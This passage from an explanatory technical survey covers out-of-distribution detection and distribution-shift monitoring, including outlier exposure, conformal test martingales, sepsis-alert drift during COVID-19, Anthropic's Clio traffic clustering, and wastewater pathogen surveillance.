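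Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging five models trained from different starting points made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

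Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing how much the pixels vary. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but less variation around them, so they "sit inside" the training distribution. If both collections have the same average, the difference in their expected log-likelihoods is approximately

½ tr[*H*(*C*₂ − *C*₁)]

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the covariance matrices of the training and foreign pictures, and *H* describes how the log-likelihood curves around the shared average. At a peak the curvature is negative. The difference in variance is negative as well, because the house numbers vary less, so the product is positive and the foreign pictures come out as more likely. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers showed that this holds whatever values the model learns. The explanation also predicts that greying a picture, which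 reduces its variation, should raise its likelihood, and it did.

The underlying problem is that a likely input need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that the coin had changed.

One partial repair, from 2019, is the likelihood ratio. It compares the likelihoods that two models give the same input, which cancels out whatever makes a picture easy for both. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* illustrates how this separates familiar from foreign data better than plain likelihood does. Plain likelihood can still catch some crude anomalies. In the 2018 work on outlier exposure, a different generative model trained on CIFAR-10 detected one type of random noise perfectly, but its AUROC for house numbers was 0.158, far worse than guessing.

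### Outlier exposure

All the scores so far can work with familiar data alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, asked whether practice on stand-in anomalies would help a model detect other anomalies that it had never met. They took a trained classifier and trained it further on two sets of examples at once, minimizing

E_in[−log *p*_y(*x*)] + λ E_out[*H*(*U*; *p*(*x*′))]

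The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over familiar inputs *x*, and *p*_y(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The second term averages over stand-in anomalies *x*′. It is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution *U*, which gives every class the same probability, and the model's answer:

*H*(*U*; *p*) = −(1/*k*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *k* is the number of classes. The setting λ balances the two terms. In the earlier example, the aeroplane's probabilities were about 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001, which gives a cross-entropy of 4.01. If the classifier gave each class a third instead, the cross-entropy would fall to log 3, or 1.10. Training on such examples therefore pushes the model towards answering "I can't tell" when it meets a stand-in, and the largest softmax probability becomes a better novelty score.

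For classifiers of small pictures, the stand-ins came from a huge collection of web images called 80 Million Tiny Images, after the researchers had removed everything that also appears in the CIFAR collections. Classifiers of larger pictures practised on another big image collection, and text classifiers on sentences from Wikipedia. The test anomalies came from separate datasets, including textures, scenes, house numbers and several kinds of artificial noise. The researchers also chose λ on a further set of anomalies, so they did not tune the method to the test. These are the average AUROCs for six of the classifiers:

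| What the classifier learned to sort | Softmax alone | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 0.616 | 0.893 |

A collection scraped from the web on that scale almost certainly contains textures and scenes much like those in the tests, even if the exact pictures differ, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar images. The artificial noise is a stricter test because the stand-ins were natural images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC still rose from 0.799 to 0.998 on pictures whose pixels each took one of two values at random. With a generative model, however, outlier exposure raised AUROC for the same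 kind of noise only from 0.442 to 0.565, barely better than guessing.

Familiar pictures with added noise did not work as stand-ins, because the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other anomalies. Pictures from a generative model built to produce borderline cases helped less than real photographs did. The variety of stand-ins mattered more than their number. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as stand-ins, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.785 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the base rate. Thirty classes raised this to 0.851, and fifty only to 0.853.

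Giving more weight to the stand-in anomalies that most resembled familiar data improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made the detector slightly worse at spotting noise. Someone preparing for an unknown event would therefore have to estimate how much it is likely to differ from familiar data.

Liu and colleagues later applied the same idea to energy. They penalized familiar inputs whose energy was above one limit and stand-ins whose energy was below another, which separated the two groups' energies. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FPR@95 to 3%, from 9% with the original form of outlier exposure.

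### Ensembles that have to disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrains them, and may differ elsewhere. When the networks predict numbers, the novelty score is the variance of their predictions. When they classify, it is usually the entropy of their averaged probabilities, −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is high when the average is spread over many classes. An ensemble can detect novelty even when every network in it is overconfident. For example, if one network assigns a picture a probability of 1 for "cat" and another assigns it a probability of 1 for "dog", each has an entropy of 0, but their average assigns 0.5 to each class and has an entropy of 0.69.

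But if both networks are certain that the aeroplane is a cat, the ensemble is certain too, and training the networks from different starting points does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, Wabartha, Durand and colleagues (2020) aimed to design networks that disagree on inputs far from the training data.

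They first train a reference network *g* in the ordinary way. They then train each member *f* of the ensemble on a loss with two parts:

*L*(*f*) = *L*_err(*f*) + λ *L*_div(*f*, *g*)

The first part measures errors on the training data. The second is a penalty for resembling *g* at chosen inputs outside the data, called repulsive locations. When the networks predict numbers, their similarity at an input *x* is exp(−‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 if their outputs are equal and approaches 0 as the outputs move apart. A larger σ means the outputs must differ more before the similarity becomes small. Repulsive locations can be training inputs with added noise or, as in outlier exposure, examples from another dataset. Outlier exposure trains a single network to make uncertain predictions on these examples, whereas here each network's predictions can be confident as long as the networks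 disagree.

The approach is possible because large networks have more parameters than the data can determine. Wabartha and colleagues proved that a linear model with more parameters than data points can fit all its training data perfectly and still differ from *g* by an arbitrarily large amount at a chosen repulsive location. The evidence for real networks is experimental.

In one experiment, the networks learned to read handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as repulsive locations. Given pictures of letters in various typefaces, individual networks were almost certain of their answers, with an average entropy of 0.04, but their averaged answer had an entropy of 1.56. Accuracy on digits was 98.7%, about the same as an ordinary ensemble's 98.6%. A single network with outlier exposure did better on Japanese characters but was extremely confident in its answers for half the letters.

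In another experiment, networks learned to steer a simulated robot arm towards a red ball. The repulsive locations were scenes with a green ball, and the test scenes had a blue one. An ordinary ensemble was more certain about the blue ball than about the red ball it had trained on, which is a serious failure for a novelty score. The new ensemble was less certain about the blue ball, as intended. It was also less certain when the target was a rectangle instead of a ball, even though its repulsive locations differed from the training scenes only in colour.

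Wabartha and colleagues interpret the change of colour as a black swan, which stretches the term. They trained on a green ball, chose their settings with a yellow one and tested on a blue one, so they had anticipated that the colour might change. Similarly, in the digit experiment, they chose the settings using handwritten letters before testing on typeface letters. The Japanese characters and the rectangle are better tests of surprise. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs three separate datasets (for training, for repulsive locations and for choosing the settings), which may be hard to find where data is scarce.

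### Which families lead in 2026

The results from 2016 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have moved on to larger images and newer kinds of network. No family of detectors has been best in every case. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on networks trained to recognize the thousand categories of ImageNet. When combined with their own method, nearest-neighbour scoring did best on two newer designs, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, while energy-based methods did best on older designs such as ResNet-50. They consider likelihood under a generative model less reliable than classifier scores.

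Hassan and colleagues change the features but keep the scoring rule. Image networks usually average each feature over the whole picture before the final layer, which dilutes a strong response in one corner. Their method also uses each feature's highest value or its variation across the picture. On Swin-B, adding the variation cut the average FPR@95 of nearest-neighbour scoring from 69% to 37%.

Many of the leading energy-based methods also edit the features first. ReAct caps unusually large values, ASH removes small ones, and SCALE multiplies them all by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that SCALE works well on some networks and fails on others because it relies on the features being zero or positive. They are in ResNet-50, but many newer networks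 allow negative features, which make the factor meaningless. In the tests by Hassan and colleagues, SCALE's average AUROC on Swin-B was 0.29, which means it usually rated a foreign picture as more familiar than a familiar one.

Guglielmo and Masana's alternative sorts a new picture's features by size, replaces each with the average value at that rank in the training data, and then computes a score such as energy. It did best of the feature-editing methods on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but SCALE beat it on ResNet-50. A team that changes its network may therefore also have to change its detector.

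A newer family of detectors uses the scores of the classes that the classifier did not choose. If a picture really shows a dog, "wolf" and "coyote" should also score fairly high, and if they don't, the picture may be something else. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this signal by training a second network to match both the probabilities and the order of classes that a first network produces. On CIFAR-10, this cut FPR@95 from 61% to 30% for foreign pictures that resemble the training classes, but outlier exposure alone reached 20%, and the two combined reached 19%. Outlier exposure, introduced eight years earlier, remains one of the strongest methods where suitable stand-ins exist.

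Denipitiyage and colleagues also report that scores based on logits tend to beat softmax probability. One reason is that softmax probabilities bunch up near 1 when the top logit is far above the rest, which hides differences still present in the logits. Their main score is the gap between the top logit and the average of the others. Like softmax, this gap doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so in the invented example above it would be 6 for both the cat and the aeroplane. On their real networks, however, it usually did about as well as energy or better, so bunching may do more harm in practice than losing the overall level.

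### The assumption behind the scores

All these methods assume that novel inputs produce unusual values of some quantity the model already computes. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that distance-based scores assume familiar inputs gather in a typical region of feature space and novel inputs tend to fall farther from it.

If a network gives a picture of an aeroplane the same feature vector as a picture of a cat, any score that depends only on that vector will be the same for both. This applies to logits, softmax probabilities, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, so no threshold on any of them can separate the two pictures. Combining several layers or networks makes such a coincidence less likely, because the pictures would have to match in all of them. Likelihood under a generative model avoids this problem because it is computed from the pixels, but the house numbers example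 showed that pixels can mislead too.

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that help with that task. Its training loss does not reward it for learning whether an object has wings, unless wings help it tell the two apart. Outlier exposure also rewards it for learning other features, but only those that distinguish the stand-in outliers used in training from the familiar data.

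## Monitors that watch a stream of inputs for change

Statisticians check whether recent inputs, as a group, still follow the old pattern. This can catch changes that single-input detectors miss, such as the switch to nine dogs for every cat. They set a limit on the rate of false alarms before monitoring begins, and their monitors often use the scores from a single-input detector.

### Comparing two batches

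A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and works out how often two batches from the same distribution would differ this much by chance. For numbers such as novelty scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. For categories, the chi-squared test compares counts. Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier answers "dog" for 45 of its latest 50 photographs, where the old pattern would give 25. Then

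χ² = (45 − 25)² / 25 + (5 − 25)² / 25 = 32

If nothing had changed, a value above 3.84 would turn up only about 5% of the time.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to language models that choose among fixed options. The test detected 95–99% of the shifts in how often each option was correct. Monitors based on the models' confidence or internal features had missed these shifts. The test works from the models' answers alone, without the correct answers.

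Whole texts and images are harder to compare because it is unclear what to count. One solution is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than guessing on examples held back from its training, the old and new inputs differ.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor runs one independent test a day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after two weeks. Saeed and colleagues used simulated streams to set their thresholds so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raised an alarm. A deployed system may run for years with no fixed end, and its operators want a limit on the chance of a false alarm that holds however long it runs.

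### Ranking each new input

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, provide such a limit. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the standard construction. The first step is to rank each new input's novelty score among the scores of *n* old inputs, which gives a conformal p-value:

*p* = (*G* + *uE*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *G* is the number of old inputs that score higher than the new one, *E* is the number of inputs with the same score as the new one (including the new input itself), and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If there are 99 old inputs and two of them score higher than the new one, with no ties, *p* lies between 0.02 and 0.03. A small *p* means that the new input is unusual compared with the old ones.

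If nothing has changed, the new input is equally likely to take any rank, so *p* is uniform between 0 and 1. More exactly, the inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If each input joins the pool after the monitor computes its p-value, successive p-values are also independent. Both properties hold for any fixed novelty score, so a poor score makes the monitor slow to detect a shift but doesn't add false alarms.

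### Betting that something has changed

The second step is to bet against uniformity. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and, before each input arrives, chooses a betting function *h*(*p*) that states how much each possible p-value will multiply her money. The function can't be negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 must be 1, so she gains nothing on average if *p* is uniform. She may use earlier p-values to choose her bet. Her winnings after *t* inputs are

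*M*ₜ = *h*₁(*p*₁) × *h*₂(*p*₂) × … × *h*ₜ(*p*ₜ)

While nothing has changed, the expected value of her winnings after the next input equals their present value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck:

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α

For α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the winnings reach 100, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs forever. The inequality does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a real shift, and an alarm does not show whether the shift is dangerous.

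A bet that pays 5 when *p* is below 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise is fair, because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1. If a shift makes half of the p-values fall below 0.1, two inputs typically bring one win and one loss. Together these multiply the winnings by 25/9, or 5/3 per input. Since (5/3)⁹ is about 99, the winnings pass 100 after about nine inputs.

A single input, however extreme, can multiply the gambler's money by at most 5, and three ordinary inputs then wipe out the gain. A bolder bet hardly helps. If it multiplies her money by 100 when *p* is below 0.005, it can multiply it by only about 0.50 otherwise. Ten ordinary inputs then reduce her money to about a thousandth of what it was, and a hundredfold win still leaves her far below the threshold. This kind of monitor therefore catches lasting shifts but misses one-off events, and it gives no advance warning if the first strange input causes the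 harm.

### When the shift comes late

In the example, the shift began with the first input. A real system usually works normally for a long time before a shift, and the gambler loses money during that time. With the bet above, her winnings typically shrink by about 31% per ordinary input (the average across gamblers stays at 1 only because a few lucky ones win a great deal). After 100 ordinary inputs, she has so little left that a shift takes about 81 inputs to detect instead of nine, and after 1,000 it takes about 730.

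In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divide the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom holds her share in cash until her own starting time. A gambler who starts just after the shift has therefore lost nothing before it. As a result, the detection delay grows only logarithmically with the time before the shift, and they proved that no method with the same limit on false alarms can improve on logarithmic growth for all shift times. In experiments with 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs before the shift, their monitor detected it two to five times as fast as earlier monitors.

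Contamination also slows detection. If each new input joins the pool of old ones, the strange inputs that follow a shift soon make later strange inputs look normal. Ranking against a fixed reference set avoids this, but any quirk of that set then affects every p-value, and the classical proof no longer holds. Liu, Prinster and Orabona charge the gambler a fee on each bet to cover the possible error. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probabilities of the next rank given the earlier ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed set of 500 benign scores without such a proof, so the evidence for its false alarm rates comes from experiments over limited periods.

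The guarantee is also doubtful if the monitored model keeps learning while in use, because learning can change the model's scores even if the inputs have not changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this case.

### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A standard martingale responds to any lasting departure from the old pattern, and most such departures may be harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, staff don't need an alarm, because the training data covers these patients well and their risk is easier to predict. An alarm is needed if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children. The new microbe would cause a concept shift, which means that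 the right answer for the same input changes.

WATCH adapts to mild covariate shifts by weighting the old cases:

*p* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [1(*v*ᵢ > *v*) + *u* · 1(*v*ᵢ = *v*)]

The sum runs over the old cases and the new one. *v* is the new case's score, *v*ᵢ are the scores in the sum, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to how much more common that kind of input has become. If the share of young patients doubles, their old records count twice as much. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones estimates the weights. The null hypothesis is now that these weights are right and that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed. A second, unweighted martingale uses only the inputs, and comparing the two martingales helps identify the cause.

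| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to adapt to |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues compared standard and weighted martingales on medical expenditure records, with a harmless shift after the 500th case. Only the standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms. When they brightened small photographs, the weighted martingale ignored mild and medium changes but raised an alarm at the most severe level. It detected concept shifts in three datasets after 116 to 190 cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the model's errors directly. Standard martingales were just as fast, so the advantage of weighting is avoiding needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory by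 adding a condition missing from the paper's first four versions, that each new case must be independent of the order of the earlier ones once their values are known.

WATCH scores a prediction against the true answer, which in medicine may arrive late or never. Several methods try to work with fewer true answers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues in which a second model estimates the first model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true answers with many machine-made ones and uses the true ones to correct the bias of the rest. Its monitor raises an alarm only when the model's average error has risen by more than a set tolerance.

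In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the error passed the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a version that used only true answers raised it at about step 800. A rival that used no true answers never raised it. The test allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm. The monitor also averages the error from the start of monitoring, so a long period of low error hides a new failure. If the error jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 steps, the average takes more than 330 further steps to rise by five percentage points, even with perfect information.

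Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a monitor that learns what to bet on. A monitor that watches for one expected change is sensitive to that change but may miss others, while a broad one reacts slowly to every change. Theirs updates its bets as inputs arrive, and one version uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. Its limit on false alarms is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, because a false alarm will eventually occur. The average time before the first one has a set minimum, though that minimum holds only approximately with a finite reference set.

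They also tested it on clinical notes drafted by AI at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known software update. The monitors that learned detected the change substantially faster than fixed ones, and the language model's questions showed that clinicians restructured the drafts or cut unnecessary content less often after the update. The shift was real, and many of the rheumatologists said that the notes had improved.

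### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In 2020, COVID-19 put hospitals in a situation close to the new microbe example. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

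| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Between the first and last rows, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

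A simple monitor might have been quicker if it had tracked the share of patients with an alert rather than the number of alerts. One week after the first case, the share was already 10.6%, compared with 8.5% to 9.6% in all earlier weeks of the study. The number of alerts was still within its range for the preceding two months, because there were fewer patients to trigger them. These figures pool 24 hospitals, and those for a single hospital would be noisier.

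This is a less clear example of a model going wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share, and the study did not measure the model's accuracy. Monitoring the alert rate also could not have settled whether the alerts were spurious. For new diseases and other "black swan" events, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor the model's performance and give clinicians an open channel for reporting problems.

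### Searching chatbot traffic for unknown misuse

The monitors so far need a record of normal inputs. Another approach is to group current traffic and let people look for patterns that nobody specified in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. A language model summarizes each conversation, an algorithm clusters similar summaries, and a language model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

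Clio exposed a network of accounts that were all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that checked conversations one by one would have missed the network. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinating, and removed them. Anthropic could not foresee every form of misuse, so it also ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before that year's American elections. The company also compared Clio's clusters with the results of its existing safety classifiers and found errors in the classifiers. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

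Clio groups similar conversations into clusters, but people still have to recognize when a cluster is suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations. The martingales have the same limitation.

### Looking for any genetic sequence that grows

Disease surveillance often relies on tests for a known target, which can't detect a pathogen until someone has described it. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* cites a new strain of mpox. The outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and researchers published the first validated test for it that August. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample doesn't require choosing a target, but it does require deciding which of billions of sequences matter.

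The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposes to look for growth. An infection that spreads freely multiplies at a roughly constant rate at first, so its sequences in wastewater should increase exponentially:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ e^(*rt*)

where *x*₀ is the starting level and *r* the growth rate. A program can search for any short sequence that follows such a curve without comparing it with a catalogue of pathogens. This defines danger by behaviour, so the new pathogen need not resemble any past one. It does rest on a theory of how dangerous pathogens behave, and a pathogen that leaves little trace in wastewater would escape it.

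The Nucleic Acid Observatory looked for growing sequences in 84 billion pairs of sequence readings from one city. According to its *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), the program identified growing sequences and organisms, but so many short sequences were growing exponentially that assembling them into longer ones became impractical. The team needs to dismiss more of them before assembly. This is hard at such a large scale because, with a billion sequences to check, a false alarm rate of one in a million still gives a thousand false alarms.

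The supply of data has grown quickly. The sequencing network that SecureBio runs with its partners covered twenty American cities in October 2025 (SecureBio, *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, 2025). By March 2026 the Observatory had become SecureBio Detection and the network had published 1.3 trillion readings (SecureBio, 2026). It had detected measles 21 times, the first time from a single case among more than a million people. These detections are evidence that the network is sensitive, but measles is a known virus, so they don't show whether growth alone would reveal an unknown one. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases among flagged sequences, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

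The fastest warning so far took seven days from sample to notification, and SecureBio hopes to reach five and eventually three. If infections double every five days, they multiply by about 2.6 in seven days and by about 1.5 in three.

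## The objection that familiar data cannot teach a model what is unfamiliar

Single-input detectors and many stream monitors depend on a novelty score that a model learned from familiar data. Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure the wrong thing. Logit-based scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which familiar label to assign, and feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. An operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, which a classifier trained only on familiar classes did not have to learn to detect. Li and colleagues therefore doubt that better formulas for the score can solve the problem.

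### Foreign pictures with familiar features

In one test, an image network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified about 95% of test pictures correctly. But using the Mahalanobis distance to pick out pictures of dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Cats were the only animals in the training data, and the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely.

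To test whether a better score could separate familiar examples from foreign ones using the same features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees both kinds during training, which no real detector can do. They took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and used three foreign collections: close-up textures, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows kinds of object outside the thousand training categories. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar pictures from foreign ones. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid.

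That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If foreign features lie in the gap between two familiar groups, like the strange animal between the greyhounds and the pugs, a nearest-neighbour score may detect them where the oracle fails. The oracle's error is therefore only an upper limit on the unavoidable error.

Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant features can hide it. Suppose an unfamiliar picture differs from the familiar ones by five standard deviations on one feature and looks ordinary on 500 others. The odd feature adds 25 to its squared Mahalanobis distance, but the ordinary features contribute about 500, give or take 32, so the extra 25 is hard to notice.

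Li and colleagues measured this effect by letting the detector keep only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the chosen directions did not carry over to other datasets. With one of the networks, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at spotting textures and wildlife. Someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot tell which directions to keep.

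### Doubt about the label is a different thing

Logit-based scores also suffer from overlapping features, and they mix uncertainty about which label fits with uncertainty caused by unfamiliar content. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a computer on it, so a good classifier should be uncertain which label to choose. When Li and colleagues tested whether logit-based scores could separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only around 0.6. The opposite error is high confidence on an unfamiliar image. After training on cars and trucks, a small network classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

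These errors are common in larger networks too. Li and colleagues used the same three foreign collections to test 14 models that were trained on ImageNet or adapted to it. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%, so about two thirds of the foreign pictures passed as familiar. Three other logit-based scores, including energy, also averaged more than 60%. When the score was the largest logit, the share of textures that passed ranged from 34% to 62% across models, and the worst model on ImageNet-OOD let 85% of the pictures through.

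They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences came from image captions, which were not in its training data, FPR@95 was about 95%, the same as for guessing. It was 83% to 88% for questions and answers adapted from Wikipedia. The failure on captions is less serious than it looks, because the caption task uses the same three labels as the training task. The change is largely a covariate shift, and there is no need to flag inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

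### Repairs that need examples of the unknown

Outlier exposure is the most obvious fix. Li and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with natural images as stand-in anomalies, and it became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like natural images. But because it had learned to be unsure about a large variety of images, it became worse at recognizing familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Its accuracy fell by more than ten points on pictures of familiar objects that came from other sources or had added noise, blur, fog and similar changes. It also became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

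A team could avoid this drawback by training a separate detector and leaving the classifier unchanged. The detector would still depend on which examples stand in for unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues examined this dependence by training a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for everything unfamiliar, represented by cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

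Two classes are a very small sample of unfamiliar data, and outlier exposure kept improving as the number of classes used to represent such data rose to about thirty. The experiment therefore shows how an extra class fails when its examples are narrow, but it is weak evidence of how well a broad collection would work.

Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, which helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. Both scores are wrong about a dog that has the features of a cat.

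### Why disagreement between networks fades

Ensembles and Bayesian methods try to measure a model's lack of knowledge directly. They divide the total uncertainty about a label into two parts:

*H*(average prediction) = average of *H*(each prediction) + disagreement

where *H* is entropy. The average entropy, called aleatoric uncertainty, is high when each network is unsure by itself, as with a blurred photograph. The disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, is high when the networks are confident but contradict one another. A Bayesian method calculates the same two parts over a whole distribution of plausible parameter values.

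Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as familiar data accumulates, which makes it a doubtful sign of novelty. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times can estimate the chance of heads to within about five percentage points, and after 10,000 tosses to within about half a point. She is then almost certain about the coin but has learned nothing about whether someone will replace it with a die. Li and colleagues point out that a model with unlimited familiar data would likewise be certain of its parameters and have no epistemic uncertainty left, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which learned to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

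The argument assumes that familiar data can determine the parameters. It did in this test because the features were fixed and the model had to learn only one linear layer. Familiar data may leave many of a large network's parameters undetermined, so disagreement need not disappear in principle, as Wabartha and colleagues prove for linear models.

In practice, epistemic uncertainty often shrinks even when theory predicts that it should be high, such as when training data is scarce. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) found that it collapsed in large models, sometimes even with little training data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. Kirsch proved a simpler case, in which several groups of networks each average their predictions. Disagreement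 between the groups vanishes as they grow, because their averages converge.

Suppose half of all networks are certain that an aeroplane is a cat and the other half are certain that it is a dog. The disagreement between single networks is 0.69, but between teams of 100 networks it is only about 0.005, because nearly every team gives each animal a probability close to 50%. The total uncertainty is still 0.69, though almost all of it is now within each team's own prediction, so a score based on total entropy would still detect it.

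This may be why less disagreement doesn't always mean worse detection. When Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into larger ensembles, disagreement about images of house numbers fell sharply and detection slowly got worse. When Kirsch widened simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement also fell, but detection of clothing pictures improved slightly.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, attribute part of the collapse to arithmetic. If four of five networks are certain that a picture shows a cat and the fifth assigns 1% to "dog", disagreement makes up only 22% of the total uncertainty. This is the largest share possible for five predictions with the same total uncertainty, which they proved for two classes and conjecture for more. Disagreement can therefore be only a small share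 of the uncertainty when networks are confident, though the maximum is higher for larger ensembles. In their experiments, increasing the networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters reduced the share of disagreement to about 20%, yet the detection of three held-out classes improved. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so foreign inputs can still rank above familiar ones even if every score shrinks.

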